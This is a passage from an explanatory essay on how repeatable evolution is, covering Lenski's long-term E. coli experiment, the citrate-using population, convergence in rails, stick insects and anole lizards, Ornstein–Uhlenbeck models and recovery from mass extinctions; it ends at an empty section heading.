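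All twelve populations began as copies of one clone in the same environment, so comparing them tests how unpredictable evolution is. Blount and colleagues report that every population became much fitter, grew faster and evolved larger cells. Beneficial mutations accumulated in many of the same genes, though rarely at the same DNA letter. These results give some support to counting "mutations in these genes" as a target, but almost none to counting one exact sequence as a target.

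The populations have also come to differ in how they mutate. Maddamsetti and Grant (2020), in *Divergent Evolution of Mutation Rates and Biases in the Long-Term Evolution Experiment*, reanalysed a record of the populations' DNA over 60,000 generations that Good and colleagues published in 2017. They found that each population has its own rates of single-letter changes, small insertions and deletions, and jumps by mobile pieces of DNA. Some mutations had raised these rates and others had lowered them. So if we track only fitness, the rules for how it changes now differ among the twelve populations, although nobody changed their environment.

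Even so, the populations are similar in fitness. Lenski, Wiser and colleagues (2015), in *Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories*, measured the fitness of nine of them at 40,000, 50,000 and 60,000 generations. They mixed each population with a standard strain, let the two compete for three days and compared their growth rates. Across more than 1,100 competitions, a typical pair of populations differed in fitness by several percent. By then the populations grew roughly 70% faster than their ancestor in such competitions, so chance had a small effect compared with the gain.

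The remaining differences have persisted, however. Three of the nine populations had evolved mutation rates about 100 times the original, and these were the three fittest at every time point. Another population, Ara+1, was at least 4% less fit than any other. It gained only 2.5% over the last 20,000 generations, compared with an average of 5.1%. This is unexpected, because beneficial mutations usually help less in bacteria that are already fit, which should let the least fit population catch up. Lenski and colleagues think that Ara+1 has reached a region of the fitness landscape with fewer opportunities to improve. It is still in the basin for high fitness, but may not be in one for fitness as high as the others'.

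Evolution probably looks more uniform across the nine populations than it would across all twelve. Lenski and colleagues left out the other three because the standard test no longer works on them. Two no longer form colonies that researchers can count reliably, and the third has a new source of food.

### A fitness target without a ceiling

If the populations are climbing a peak, their fitness should eventually stop rising. In 2013, Wiser and colleagues compared two curves with the first 50,000 generations of data. Lenski and colleagues give the best-fitting versions, where w is average fitness relative to the ancestor and t is the number of generations:

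*hyperbola: w = 1 + 0.7007t / (t + 4431)*

*power law: w = (0.00515t + 1)^0.0950.*

Both curves rise quickly and then flatten, but the hyperbola approaches a ceiling of about 1.70, while the power law has no ceiling. The power law fit the data much better. When Wiser and colleagues fit both curves to only the first 20,000 generations, the power law predicted later generations accurately, while the hyperbola predicted too little improvement.

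Lenski and colleagues then tested both curves on new measurements. The hyperbola predicted a gain of 1.3% between 40,000 and 60,000 generations, and the power law predicted 3.9%. The actual gain was 5.1%, so if the power law is wrong, it predicts too little improvement.

These results are a problem for the target "at or near a fitness peak", since the populations showed no sign of reaching a peak after 60,000 generations in a constant environment. They support targets defined as a given level of fitness. If the power law keeps holding, average fitness would reach 1.5 after about 14,000 generations, 2 after about 290,000 and 3 after about 20 million. At 6.6 generations a day, the last two would take almost 120 years and more than 8,000 years. In Krakovna and Kumar's terms, the average would fix each of these targets, because it would pass each level and stay above it. The populations would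 therefore reach narrower targets the longer they evolve.

The comparison rules out a ceiling near 1.70, but a curve that levelled off at 2.5 could look almost the same as the power law so far, because the power law takes about 3 million generations to get that high. The curve's shape also reveals little about why progress is slowing. *The impact of macroscopic epistasis on long-term evolutionary dynamics* (2014) compared different models with 50,000 generations of data from the experiment and found that a slowing rise in fitness barely distinguishes between them, including models in which mutations don't directly affect each other. If progress is slowing partly because the population is using up a limited supply of beneficial mutations, fitness would eventually have to stop rising, however well a power law fits until then.

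Two objections to fitness as a target can be checked in these populations. One is that fitness may not rank types consistently, as with the three types of mice that displace one another in a cycle. Lenski and colleagues cite an earlier study that ran hundreds of competitions among 21 samples from one of the populations and found no significant sign of such cycles. Later types seem to be better in this environment, not just better than the types they replaced.

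The other objection is that the ranking may depend on how one measures fitness. Fink and Manhart (2026), in *Quantifying microbial fitness in high-throughput experiments*, compared two common measures. Both use the logarithm of the factor by which each competitor grows in a day. Fitness per cycle is the evolved population's logarithm minus the ancestor's, and fitness per generation is the evolved population's logarithm divided by the ancestor's, minus 1.

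Suppose one population scores 5 while the ancestor scores 4, and another scores 3.9 while the ancestor scores 3. The first population is fitter per cycle (1 against 0.9), but the second is fitter per generation (0.30 against 0.25). The ancestor's score can differ between the two competitions because its rival uses up some of the food. Fink and Manhart applied both measures to Lenski's populations and found the same long-term rise in fitness with each. But the populations' rankings differed between the measures at almost every time point, and so did the fittest population overall. We can therefore be confident that these populations move toward higher fitness, but not about which has moved furthest.

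### The population that grows on citrate

The medium in Lenski's experiment contains citrate for chemical reasons, not as food. Many bacteria can live on citrate, but *E. coli* normally can't when oxygen is present. Biologists had reported only one earlier *E. coli* mutant that could. After more than 31,000 generations, one of the twelve populations evolved this ability, and its numbers rose several-fold. The other eleven still hadn't evolved it after 65,000 generations, although it would have benefited them greatly.

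Blount and colleagues describe two possible explanations for the ability to use citrate. It might come from one extremely rare mutation that could have happened in any population at any time, or it might depend on earlier mutations that only this population had acquired. Selection couldn't have favoured those earlier mutations for making citrate use possible later, so the population must have acquired them by chance or because they had some other benefit.

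In work published in 2008, Blount, Lenski and another colleague used the frozen samples to distinguish these explanations. They revived clones from 16 points in the population's history and let them evolve again, thousands of times in total. Only clones from generation 20,000 or later evolved the ability again. The Scientist's *Evolution loves history* reports that clones from the first 15,000 generations never did. At least one earlier mutation had made the ability more likely to evolve. If a single rare mutation were enough, clones from every period should have had about the same small chance of evolving it.

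Later work found that citrate use would have been slightly beneficial even to the original ancestor. But in the early generations, mutations that improved growth on glucose gave a much larger advantage, so bacteria with those mutations would have outcompeted a rare citrate user. As these mutations accumulated, they made citrate use harmful. Further mutations between generations 10,000 and 29,000 made it slightly beneficial again, and some of them seem to have helped the bacteria grow on acetate, a waste product of glucose. By then large improvements were no longer sweeping through the population, so weak citrate users lasted long enough to acquire the mutations that made the ability so valuable.

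The population therefore moved away from the trait target "grows on citrate" while its fitness rose. A biologist with only the fitness measurements from those generations would have had no reason to suspect this. The case also supports both of Gould's claims, because twelve identical starts led to different outcomes and later starts within the same population had different chances of success.

It is harder to say whether the ancestor was in the basin for citrate use. The ability evolved once in about 750,000 generations across the twelve populations, counting the eleven that had not evolved it by generation 65,000. If the chance per generation had been constant, a single population would need about 750,000 generations on average, or roughly 310 years at the experiment's pace. One event is weak support for an estimate, and the replays show that the chance was not constant. The other eleven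 populations could still evolve the ability, so the ancestor may be inside the basin if there is no time limit, but it is outside any reasonable basin if the limit is 65,000 generations.

The answer also depends on the environment. Blount and colleagues mention a later study that obtained more *E. coli* mutants able to use citrate, but only by applying long, intense selection for this ability. Ashley Taylor's *Similar Data, Different Conclusions* describes a dispute over work in which the ability appeared sooner than in Lenski's flasks. The researchers stressed that this happened without new genetic information, and others disagreed about whether that was relevant to evolutionary theory. Taylor considers the debate more about semantics than science.

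The faster results are compatible with the replays on the question of basins, because selecting for citrate use changes the rule and may make the same target easier to reach. In Lenski's medium, a weak citrate user has to compete with bacteria that are rapidly improving on glucose. Only replays in that medium can test whether the earlier mutations mattered there.

### When the fitter lineage loses

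In another of Lenski's populations, one lineage was clearly less fit than another early on but eventually drove it extinct. Blount and colleagues report that when researchers revived four closely related clones from that early period and let them evolve again, the descendants of the less fit clones tended to win. Epistasis between mutations in two genes made these descendants more likely to acquire mutations with large benefits.

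A population's current fitness does not always predict how fit it will become. Altair's ordering would rank the fitter lineage higher, but the less fit lineage was in a better position to reach high fitness later.

Another replay involved a virus that infects *E. coli*. The virus can evolve to enter the bacteria through a different surface molecule, but whether it did depended on which mutations the bacteria had acquired. The researchers kept conditions in the flask the same, but the bacteria were evolving too, so for a biologist tracking only the virus, the rule for how it evolved kept changing.

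### Replays with ancient proteins

The starting points so far are living bacteria or viruses, or samples frozen within the past few decades. Biologists can go further back by inferring an ancient protein's sequence from those of its modern descendants and making the protein in the laboratory. Joseph Thornton's laboratory has used such proteins to study an "epistatic ratchet" (2009), replay evolution from different ancestors (2021) and study how predictability decays over time (2022).

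An epistatic ratchet can prevent a population from evolving back to an earlier genotype. Suppose mutation X changes a protein so that it responds to a new hormone instead of an old one. A later mutation, W, improves the new response but makes the old form of the protein unstable. If the environment then changes so that the old response is useful again, reversing X alone produces a broken protein. Reversing W alone doesn't restore the old response, so selection doesn't favour it. The population left the old genotype's basin of attraction when W became fixed, without any decline in fitness.

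A ratchet is a stronger obstacle than the one in the reverse-evolution experiment on an enzyme, where many changes persisted because they didn't harm the original activity. A ratchet can prevent the activity itself from returning, at least by reversing the earlier mutations. The population might still recover it through different mutations, so a ratchet that rules out a genotype target doesn't necessarily rule out a trait target.

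Replays from different ancestral proteins follow the same logic as Travisano's experiment, but their starting points can be separated by far more time than 2,000 generations. As a protein evolves, epistasis changes the effects of mutations, so a mutation's effect in an ancestor becomes a poorer guide to its effect in later descendants. If the correlation between the two effects halved every 100 million years, it would be 0.5 after 100 million years but only about 0.03 after 500 million. The set of sequences in which a particular mutation increases fitness would gradually change, even if selection favoured the same function throughout.

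### From flasks to the history of life

For an animal that breeds once a year, 500 million years is more than 6,000 times as many generations as Lenski's bacteria have completed. Results from the bacteria can still refute a universal claim. The citrate population shows that identical populations in identical environments don't always evolve the same important traits, and the maltose experiment shows that selection can erase most of the effect of history.

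It is much riskier to extrapolate how often differences between populations build on each other, as they did before the citrate users appeared, and how often later adaptation erases them. At 30,000 generations, nobody could have predicted from fitness measurements which of the twelve populations was about to gain a new food source. If the experiment had stopped then, it would have shown twelve populations following much the same path.

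The range of starts is also narrow, since most replays compare descendants of one clone or strains of one species. Evidence that convergence weakens as lineages spend longer apart suggests that these comparisons overstate how wide the basins are for distantly related organisms. There is no obvious way to check this by measuring fitness. Biologists can put two strains of *E. coli* in a flask and see which grows faster, but they can't do the same with a whale and a fish, so they have to compare traits instead.

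Finally, Lenski and colleagues keep the environment as constant as they can. That makes the experiment a clean test of internal noise, but it omits the lasting climate changes and mass extinctions on which much of Gould's case rested. Gaining fitness for 60,000 generations on glucose is evidence that a population can adapt to one constant environment. The maltose experiment changed the environment once, by replacing glucose with maltose, and every population survived.

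## Repeated evolution in nature

Dolphins, herrings and ichthyosaurs (extinct marine reptiles) have much the same streamlined shape, although the ancestors of dolphins and ichthyosaurs walked on land. The British paleontologist Simon Conway Morris thinks such convergent evolution is common enough to refute Gould's claim that life would evolve very differently if its history were replayed. In his view, physics and the environment leave only a limited number of designs that work, and lineages with different starting points repeatedly evolve them. He expects evolution to produce intelligence sooner or later, since primates, crows and whales seem to have evolved it separately.

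In Flint's terms, Conway Morris claims that evolution has wide basins of attraction and small target sets. McShea similarly treats convergence as an example of plasticity.

The best evidence comes from lineages that started far apart. Vertebrates and octopuses both have camera-like eyes, but their last common ancestor had at most a simple light-sensitive spot. Their eyes are wired in opposite directions, so both lineages reached the target "an eye that focuses an image", but only vertebrates reached "an eye wired like ours". Plants have evolved a more efficient form of photosynthesis, called C4, more than 60 times. Enzymes with quite different overall structures have evolved the same arrangement of three amino acids at their active site more than 20 times.

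Some lineages converge on the same changes to a protein. Biologists compared 21 insect species from six orders that have adapted to a group of plant and toad poisons. At the sites involved in resistance, they found 76 different amino acid changes, 58 of which had occurred in at least two lineages. Thirty of the changes were at just two positions in the protein. This is close to a genotype target, probably because few changes can block the poison without breaking the protein.

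These examples show that several starting points can lead to the same result. They don't show how many similar starting points led to other results, or whether a lineage would return to the same result after a disturbance.

### A rail that lost flight twice

The white-throated rail is a bird that can fly on Madagascar but not on Aldabra, an atoll in the Seychelles. Hume and Martill, in *Repeated evolution of flightlessness in Dryolimnas rails* (2019), concluded from fossils that rails on Aldabra have lost flight twice. Wing bones at least 127,000 years old closely match those of the flightless rails there today. The sea then covered the whole atoll and wiped out its land animals. Rails were back by about 100,000 years ago, and a leg bone from that time is sturdier than those of the flying rails on Madagascar.

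The evidence that flight was lost twice consists of very few bones, although Hume and Martill call it irrefutable. According to *A terrestrial vertebrate palaeontological review of Aldabra Atoll*, the older fossils are a complete left wing bone and part of a right one, so they could come from a single bird. If that bird was flightless, though, it is hard to avoid the conclusion that flight was lost a second time, because its relatives couldn't have flown away from the flood and the neighbouring islands seem to have been under water too.

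In *Rapid loss of flight in the Aldabra white-throated rail*, van de Crommenacker, Bunbury and colleagues (2019) used DNA to confirm that the Aldabra birds' closest relatives are the rails on Madagascar. They estimate that the present population lost flight within at most 80,000 to 130,000 years. They calibrated this estimate using the date when the islands last emerged from the sea, so it isn't a fully independent check on the fossils.

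The population that drowned in the flood did not recover, since an extinct population has left its basin permanently. New birds flew in from Madagascar and evolved in the same direction, so an optimizing system that recovered from the flood would have to include Madagascar as well as Aldabra. Both populations also came from the same species, so this is closer to repeating an experiment from one starting state than to testing how wide the basin is.

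After the flood, Aldabra regained a flightless rail but did not return to the target "the same animals as before". Giant tortoises, which can float across the sea, came back. An iguana and several smaller lizards also returned, but most of them later died out. The atoll's own species of petrel, duck and horned crocodile never reappeared.

Other birds provide better evidence about the width of the basin. Van de Crommenacker and colleagues report that birds from 26 families have lost flight on islands, and that more than a quarter of living rail species are flightless. The basin for "flightless on an island without predators" therefore includes many kinds of birds. The target is also large, because there are far more ways to make a wing useless for flight than to build one that works.

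This target is only advantageous while the environment stays the same. *Convergent morphological responses to loss of flight in rails* describes the loss of flight as rapid and irreversible. When people brought cats to Aldabra, the rails on two of its islands disappeared instead of evolving flight again. One of these islands, Picard, now has more than 2,500 rails, but only because people removed the cats and, in 1999, released 18 rails from elsewhere on the atoll.

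### Stick insects that return to a balance

For some traits, biologists can watch a wild population move back toward its target. *Evolution repeats itself in replicate long-term studies in the wild* (Nosil, de Carvalho and colleagues, 2024) combines 30 years of records on a Californian stick insect, *Timema cristinae*. The insects are either plain green, which hides them on a shrub with broad leaves, or green with a white stripe, which hides them on a shrub with needle-like leaves. They have one generation a year, and the records cover 10 separate populations for at least a decade each.

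In all 10 populations, the share of striped insects tended to fall after a year in which it was high and rise after a year in which it was low. Nosil and colleagues attribute this to birds that learn to look for whichever type is common, which gives the rarer type an advantage. They measured this tendency with a number, D, that relates each year's share to the change that follows. D averaged −0.48, which means that a population with 10 percentage points too many striped insects would lose roughly five of those points by the next year.

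Sampling error can produce some of this pattern. If researchers happen to catch too many striped insects one year, the striped share will probably seem to fall the next, even if the population hasn't changed. A field experiment by Nosil and colleagues provides stronger evidence. They put insects on bushes in mixtures ranging from 5% to 95% striped and later counted the survivors. The more common striped insects were, the worse they survived compared with green ones. The results predicted a balance at 75% striped on the shrub with needle-like leaves, where wild populations average 70%.

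This is an attractor in Flint's sense, with selection as the cause. But the target varies by place, mostly with how much of each shrub grows there. The populations also keep fluctuating. Selection as strong as Nosil and colleagues measured should shrink the swings over time, but they found no sign that it does. Genetic drift doesn't explain this, because the yearly changes were 1.3 to 2.7 times as large as drift and this kind of selection would produce together. Something else, perhaps the weather or migration, keeps pushing the populations away from their balance.

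The result is less repeatable over longer periods. A related species, *Timema podura*, lives on the same two kinds of shrub, but on the needle-leaved one it has evolved a grey or brown form instead of a striped one. When Nosil and colleagues released striped and dark *T. cristinae* on that shrub, the striped ones survived better. *T. podura* may lack the stripe because the right mutations never became established. It lacks at least one of the large DNA rearrangements associated with the stripe in *T. cristinae*. The two species also live hundreds of kilometres apart, so their surroundings may favour different colours. Both species have reached the target "hard to see on this shrub", but only *T. cristinae* has reached "striped".

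### A model of a trait with an optimum

Most lineages change too slowly for anyone to watch them return to a target. Biologists instead measure living species, work out how they are related, and ask which model of evolution would best explain their differences. The usual model of a trait with a target is the Ornstein–Uhlenbeck model:

*dX = α(θ − X)dt + σdW.*

X is a species' average value for a trait such as leg length, and dX is its change over a short time dt. θ is the optimum, and α is the strength of the pull toward it. The last term, σdW, adds random changes whose size depends on σ. If α is zero, the trait changes only at random, which biologists call Brownian motion.

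A species takes an average of ln(2)/α, or about 0.69/α, to cover half the distance to the optimum. If α is 0.5 per million years, this half-life is about 1.4 million years. Suppose the optimal leg length for a lizard is 60 mm and a lineage starts at 40 mm. Its expected leg length is 50 mm after 1.4 million years, 55 mm after 2.8 million, and almost exactly 60 mm after 10 million.

Because of random changes, lineages with the same optimum still differ in leg length. In the long run, the variance among them is σ²/2α. If σ² is 4 mm² per million years, the variance is 4 mm², and about 95% of lineages have leg lengths within 4 mm of the optimum. Without the pull, the 95% range would be about 12 mm either side of the starting value after 10 million years, and still growing. The model therefore describes both the width of the target and how quickly lineages approach it.

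But the model can't be used to measure how wide the basin is, because it assumes that every value is in the basin. The pull always points toward the optimum and gets stronger with distance, so in the model even a lizard with legs a kilometre long would evolve toward 60 mm. If the model fits a group of species well, that is evidence of a pull only over the range of values those species and their ancestors had.

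The pull is also different from natural selection within a population. The rails on Aldabra lost flight in a small fraction of 1.4 million years, so selection can often work much faster than the half-lives in these models. For example, *Reconstructed evolutionary patterns for crocodile-line archosaurs* estimates α at 0.016 for the body size of crocodiles and their extinct relatives, which gives a half-life of 43 million years. Selection is very unlikely to need that long to make a crocodile somewhat smaller. *A cautionary note on the use of Ornstein Uhlenbeck models* (Cooper, Thomas and colleagues, 2015) suggests that the process among species is more like a trait following an optimum that is itself moving.

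Cooper and colleagues also warn that biologists often wrongly favour the model with an optimum. They simulated traits that wandered at random, then used a standard statistical test to compare models with and without an optimum. The test should have wrongly favoured an optimum about 5% of the time. With 25 species, it did so about 10% of the time if new species formed at a steady rate, and up to 19% if they formed at an increasing rate. Half of the published studies that Cooper and colleagues surveyed used no more than 58 species.

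Errors in the data make the problem much worse. Cooper and colleagues added a random error to each species, equal to the change that would build up in 5% of the group's history. With 100 species, the test then favoured an optimum 81% of the time. Errors make close relatives look less alike than they are. A pull toward an optimum also makes relatives less alike, so in the test, error looks like a pull toward an optimum. Using more species doesn't help. With 1,000 species, an error of just 1% produced a false optimum more than 99% of the time.

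Grabowski, Pienaar and colleagues (2023), in *A Cautionary Note on "A Cautionary Note…"*, replied that this warning is misleading. Cooper and colleagues tested only models in which all species share one optimum, whereas biologists mainly use the method to ask whether species in different environments have different optima. When Grabowski and colleagues repeated some of the simulations, they found clear evidence of a half-life shorter than the group's history in at most 4% of runs, even with only 25 species. In most other false positives, the estimated pull was barely different from no pull. They add that standard methods can correct for measurement error.

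Both sides agree that researchers should look at the strength of the pull toward an optimum, not just at which model fits best. The original warning still matters for whether a whole group of species has one attractor, because testing that requires a model with a single optimum. The reply is more relevant to species that have adapted to several different habitats.

### Anoles on four islands

Anoles are small lizards that have evolved into similar sets of species on the four largest Caribbean islands: Cuba, Hispaniola, Jamaica and Puerto Rico. Biologists sort most of them into six types by where they live: crown-giant, trunk-crown, trunk, trunk-ground, grass-bush and twig. A twig anole has short legs and a gripping tail, and it creeps along thin branches. The twig anoles of Cuba look almost the same as those of Puerto Rico but evolved separately.

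*Exceptional Convergence on the Macroevolutionary Landscape in Island Lizard Radiations* (Mahler, Ingram and colleagues, 2013) tested how far this similarity extends. *Lookalike Lizards and the Predictability of Evolution* (Yong, 2013) reports that the team measured traits of 100 of the 119 species on these islands, including body, leg and tail length and the sticky pads on their toes. The team included species with no obvious counterpart on another island, so the sample wasn't limited to apparent cases of convergence.

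They used a method that Ingram and Mahler describe in *SURFACE*. A computer program starts with the measurements and the family tree. It adds optima to branches of the tree as long as this improves the fit enough to justify the extra complexity. Then it checks whether lineages in different parts of the tree could share an optimum. The researchers don't specify which species look alike, so the method avoids the problem of choosing the target after seeing the results.

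Anole Annals' *World Congress Of Herpetology 7* (2012), which summarizes a talk on this work, reports that separate lineages had independently reached close to half of the optima in the best model. Data simulated under several models without this kind of convergence rarely showed as much of it. Cooper and colleagues recommend this kind of comparison with simulations.

If we treat all the anoles on an island as the system, it tends toward a target state in which most of the six types are present. A single lineage doesn't evolve into a twig anole from every starting point. It may become a grass-bush or crown-giant anole instead, perhaps depending on which places other lizards already occupy. Four islands are a small sample, although each one contains many lineages.

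Slightly more than half of the optima were not shared. Hispaniola has an anole that lives entirely in leaf litter, and Cuba has one that lives along streams and another that specializes in rock walls. None of these has a counterpart on the other islands. Mahler and colleagues concluded that a larger area makes it easier for lineages to reach new adaptive peaks. If so, evolution on a small island may look more repeatable partly because its lizards can reach fewer peaks.

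The degree of convergence also depends on what one measures. *Plasticity and evolutionary convergence in the locomotor skeleton* compared the skeletons of 259 males from 95 anole species and described the convergence as "moderate, but consistent". The crown-giant, twig and grass-bush types tended to have distinctive skeletons, while the other three overlapped. Mainland anoles also fall into groups of similar species. *The existence and evolution of morphotypes in Anolis lizards* found that convergence was not unusually common on the mainland or the islands. According to that study, the islands differ from the mainland in having more of the different types living together.

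### Similarity by chance

The biologist Tristan Stayton used simulations to show that lineages can converge even if they evolve at random. Suppose 100 lineages each independently evolve one of 20 equally likely leg lengths. Any given lineage has a better than 99% chance of matching at least one other. If they also have to match in tail length and toe size, with 20 possibilities for each, the chance falls to about 1%. A resemblance in one trait among many species is therefore weak evidence of an attractor, while a resemblance in several independent traits is much stronger evidence.

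Stayton later proposed ways to measure convergence and compare it with chance. *Developmental tuning of mineralization drives morphological diversity of gill cover bones* describes two of these measures. C1 is the fraction by which the difference between lineages has shrunk from its past maximum. For example, if the leg lengths of two lineages once differed by as much as 10 mm and now differ by 3 mm, C1 is 0.7. C5 is the number of times lineages have entered a region of similar forms. Researchers then simulate random evolution on the same family tree many times and see how often it produces values at least as high as those observed.

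*A new, fast method to search for morphological convergence with shape data* lists Stayton's results for the six types of anole alongside those of its own method. On C1, four of the six types had converged more than chance would explain. On C5, three had, and only the crown-giants had on both measures. The new method showed significant convergence in every type except trunk anoles. As one would hope, none of the three methods showed it among the anoles that don't belong to any type.

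So chance is a poor explanation for the anoles as a whole, but the evidence for some types depends on the test. The tests are also biased towards finding convergence, because biologists defined the six types partly by how alike their members looked, which makes those members likely to seem unusually similar. Mahler and colleagues' approach is more convincing here because their program identified the groups without being given the six types.

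### Lineages that never converged

A list of convergent species leaves out the lineages that started in similar places and evolved differently. To know how wide the basin is for C4 photosynthesis, we would have to count both the 60 plant lineages that evolved it and the lineages that lived in the same hot, dry places for as long and never did. Similarly, more than a quarter of living rail species are flightless, but we would need to know what share of the rails that settled on islands without predators became flightless. That share is hard to estimate because people and the animals they brought with them have wiped out so many island rails.

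Some traits also seem to have evolved only once. No other animal has a trunk like an elephant's, and human language has no close parallel. If such traits are useful and evolution has wide basins of attraction, we might expect other lineages to have evolved them too.

The paleontologist Geerat Vermeij has replied that many apparently unique innovations may not be unique. They tend to be older than the ones that evolved repeatedly, so other lineages may have evolved them and then disappeared without leaving a trace. For example, suppose five lineages evolved the same trait, and each had a 20% chance of leaving descendants or fossils that we know about. If we know of any of them, there is a 61% chance that we know of only one, which would make the trait look unique.

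Vermeij also argues that many unique traits belong to a broader class of traits with similar functions. An elephant's trunk and an octopus's arm, for example, are both flexible organs for grasping. This is a fair point about trait targets, since whether a trait is unique depends on how narrowly we describe it. But the same argument can make almost any outcome look repeatable. "An organ for grasping" includes hands, claws and the tails of twig anoles, and it isn't surprising that evolution has reached such a large target many times.

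The argument about lost lineages is plausible but hard to check, because the evidence would be missing whether those lineages died out or never existed. It can also be used against convergence, since lineages that evolved in some other direction could have died out without a trace too.

A trait might also be unique because the first lineage to evolve it kept others from evolving it. If an island already has a twig anole, a second lineage has less to gain from moving onto twigs. The second lineage would have been in the basin of attraction if it had arrived first, so we can infer little from the one success about how wide the basin was originally.

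### Shared starting points

The anoles in Mahler's study all descend from earlier anoles, so they inherited similar legs, toe pads and ways of growing. Yong quotes the evolutionary biologist Dolph Schluter, who called the study one of the best examples of evolution repeating itself, "at least when beginning with similar ancestral material". In *Evolution of the locomotor skeleton in Anolis lizards*, Feiner, Jackson and colleagues (2021) also conclude that the skeletons reflect both the opportunities on the islands and what the lizards inherited.

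According to the philosopher Russell Powell, lineages may repeat an outcome either because selection leads them to it from different developmental starting points, or because they inherited the same developmental machinery, which tends to produce the same forms. Repetition due to shared machinery doesn't refute Gould, because if a different ancestor had survived some early extinction, its descendants might have repeated some other outcome just as reliably.

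On this test, the octopus eye is better evidence for Conway Morris's view than the second flightless rail, although the two rails are far more alike than octopus and vertebrate eyes. Octopuses and vertebrates inherited some of the same genes for detecting light, but they evolved camera eyes separately. The enzymes are probably the best case, because they evolved the same active site within quite different structures. Few other chemical arrangements seem to work as well.

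Intelligence is a weaker case than it first appears, because primates, crows and whales all inherited a backbone, a large nervous system and a brain with the same main parts from a common ancestor. Their lineages therefore started from the same region of the configuration space. Octopuses, which can also solve problems, are a more independent example, but they too are animals with nerve cells, and no plant or fungus has evolved anything similar. The basin for intelligence may be wide among animals with complex nervous systems but very narrow compared with all the forms that life could have taken.

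### Forms that mutation favours

Even unrelated lineages may converge for a reason other than selection. Mutation produces some forms more often than others, so those forms may keep appearing simply because they are easy to produce. Iain Johnston and colleagues made this argument in 2022 to explain why symmetrical and simple structures are so common in biology. They compared genomes to computer programs. A program written at random is much more likely to produce a simple pattern than a complicated one, because a simple pattern needs fewer specific instructions.

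Proteins that stick together in clusters illustrate this. Suppose a symmetrical cluster needs one kind of sticky patch, an irregular cluster needs three, and each patch requires ten particular DNA letters. A random sequence then has about a one in a million chance of coding for the symmetrical cluster and about a one in a billion billion chance of coding for the irregular one. Even if both clusters work equally well, populations will nearly always find the symmetrical one first. In real proteins, many different sequences can produce a working patch, so the true difference may be much smaller, but it goes in the same direction. In a small population, such a bias can outweigh a slight disadvantage in fitness, as in the earlier example of the two kinds of fur.

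If mutation alone led lineages to a form, that form would still be an attractor, but not because of natural selection. McShea's virus, in which mutation keeps raising the share of one RNA letter, is an example. Biologists can distinguish the two causes by checking whether lineages in different environments evolve different forms, as selection should favour, or the same forms, as a bias in mutation should favour.

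Anoles generally have short legs on twigs and longer legs near the ground, and this pattern recurs on separate islands. Mutation can't explain why leg length matches habitat, although the way anoles develop may explain why they have only a few common types. The stick insects provide more direct evidence for selection, because the survival of striped insects in the experiment changed with how common they were. Mutation still limited the options, since selection could not favour a stripe in *T. podura* if no member of that species had one.

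The rails are harder to judge. Mutations that weaken the wings must occur on both Madagascar and Aldabra, but the rails on Madagascar still fly, so selection there presumably removes such mutations. On Aldabra, selection may have favoured smaller wings because flying uses a lot of energy. Or selection may have stopped removing these mutations, which then accumulated until the birds couldn't fly. Either process would lead to a flightless rail, but only the first would make selection the cause of the attractor. The speed of the loss makes selection for smaller wings more likely, since mutations that have no effect on survival usually spread slowly through a population.

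## Mass extinctions and recovery in the fossil record

The flood that killed the rails on Aldabra was local, so birds from Madagascar could replace them. A mass extinction removes species worldwide, and their replacements have to evolve from the survivors. Paleontologists usually list five mass extinctions, at or near the ends of the Ordovician, Devonian, Permian, Triassic and Cretaceous periods. They are the closest thing in nature to the disturbances Gould had in mind when he wrote about replaying the tape of life.

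Marshall, Reddin and Dunhill (2023), in *Forty years later*, explain that extinctions form a continuum from small to large, so these five are not a separate kind of event, and the decision to single out five was somewhat arbitrary. But they are still the largest perturbations of animal life in more than 450 million years.

### How many species died, and how long recovery took

The end-Permian extinction, about 252 million years ago, was the worst mass extinction. Popular accounts often say it killed 96% of marine species. Paleontologists can't count species losses directly, because much of what distinguishes one species from another doesn't fossilize. They count losses of genera, which are groups of closely related species, and estimate species losses from those.

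Suppose every genus has three species, and 60% of genera disappear. If each species lives or dies independently, about 84% of species must have died, since 0.84 × 0.84 × 0.84 is about 0.6. If closely related species tend to die together, the figure is lower, possibly as low as 60%.

The 96% figure is the upper end of a 1979 estimate by the paleontologist David Raup. Steven Stanley revised it to about 81% in *Estimates of the magnitudes of major marine mass extinctions in earth history* (2016). He allowed for related species dying together and subtracted background extinction, the losses that would have happened anyway. According to the University of Hawaiʻi at Mānoa's *New study revises estimate of the greatest mass extinction* (2017), the older estimate had also combined two mass extinctions. The lower figure is probably better, but it still depends on how species were distributed among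 genera.

The record on land is thinner. *Distributions of extinction times from fossil ages and tree topologies* cites a count in which only three of 41 genera survived among the therapsids, the group that includes the ancestors of mammals. Family trees imply that others also survived but left no fossils from that time. The crisis seems to have lasted about a million years on land in South Africa's Karoo Basin, compared with about 61,000 years in the sea. *The base of the Lystrosaurus Assemblage Zone, Karoo Basin, predates the end-Permian* (Gastaldo, Kamo and colleagues, 2020) dates the start of a new set of land animals there to before the marine losses, so the land and marine figures may not describe the same event.

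The end-Cretaceous extinction, 66 million years ago, followed an asteroid impact during a long period of volcanic eruptions. *Sixth extinction* puts the losses at more than 70% of species, more than 50% of genera and about 17% of families. If Stanley's method is right, the end-Permian is the only one of the five mass extinctions in which more than 75% of species died out.

Recovery times vary even more, because they depend on what is measured. *Subsequent biotic crises delayed marine recovery following the late Permian mass extinction* (Foster, Danise and colleagues, 2017) describes the recovery from the end-Permian extinction as the longest after any extinction. *Taxonomic and ecologic transitions in Triassic marine bivalve communities* reports that the number of genera of bivalves (clams, mussels and their relatives) began to rise one or two million years after the extinction, but their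 ecological recovery began only after about five million. Tiny marine fossils suggest that evolution paused for only thousands of years after the end-Cretaceous extinction, but mammals took more than ten million years to start evolving new kinds of jaws for new ways of feeding.

### Removing lineages and changing the conditions

A mass extinction perturbs the state by removing lineages, and it perturbs the rule by altering the climate and ocean chemistry in which the remaining lineages evolve. A biologist who tracks one surviving lineage would count the loss of its competitors and predators as a change of rule, but a biologist who tracks all the lineages would count it as part of the change of state.

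If conditions soon return to normal, recovery mainly tests how life responds to the loss of lineages. The end-Cretaceous extinction is closer to this case because the darkness and cold after the impact were brief by geological standards. After the end-Permian extinction, conditions kept changing, so marine animals were disturbed again before they could recover. Foster and colleagues studied rocks in northern Italy and found two further periods of raised extinction over the next few million years. The number of ways of life on the sea floor increased after the second.

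The difference in losses can't explain much of the delay. The number of species has to grow about 5.3-fold to return to its old level if 19% survive, and about 3.3-fold if 30% survive. At the same steady rate of growth, the first recovery takes only 38% longer than the second. A much longer recovery therefore suggests that growth was slower, either because conditions remained poor or because the survivors were slower to form new species. Biologists disagree about how much each cause contributed, and some of the apparent delay may be due to a poor fossil record.

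### Bad genes or bad luck

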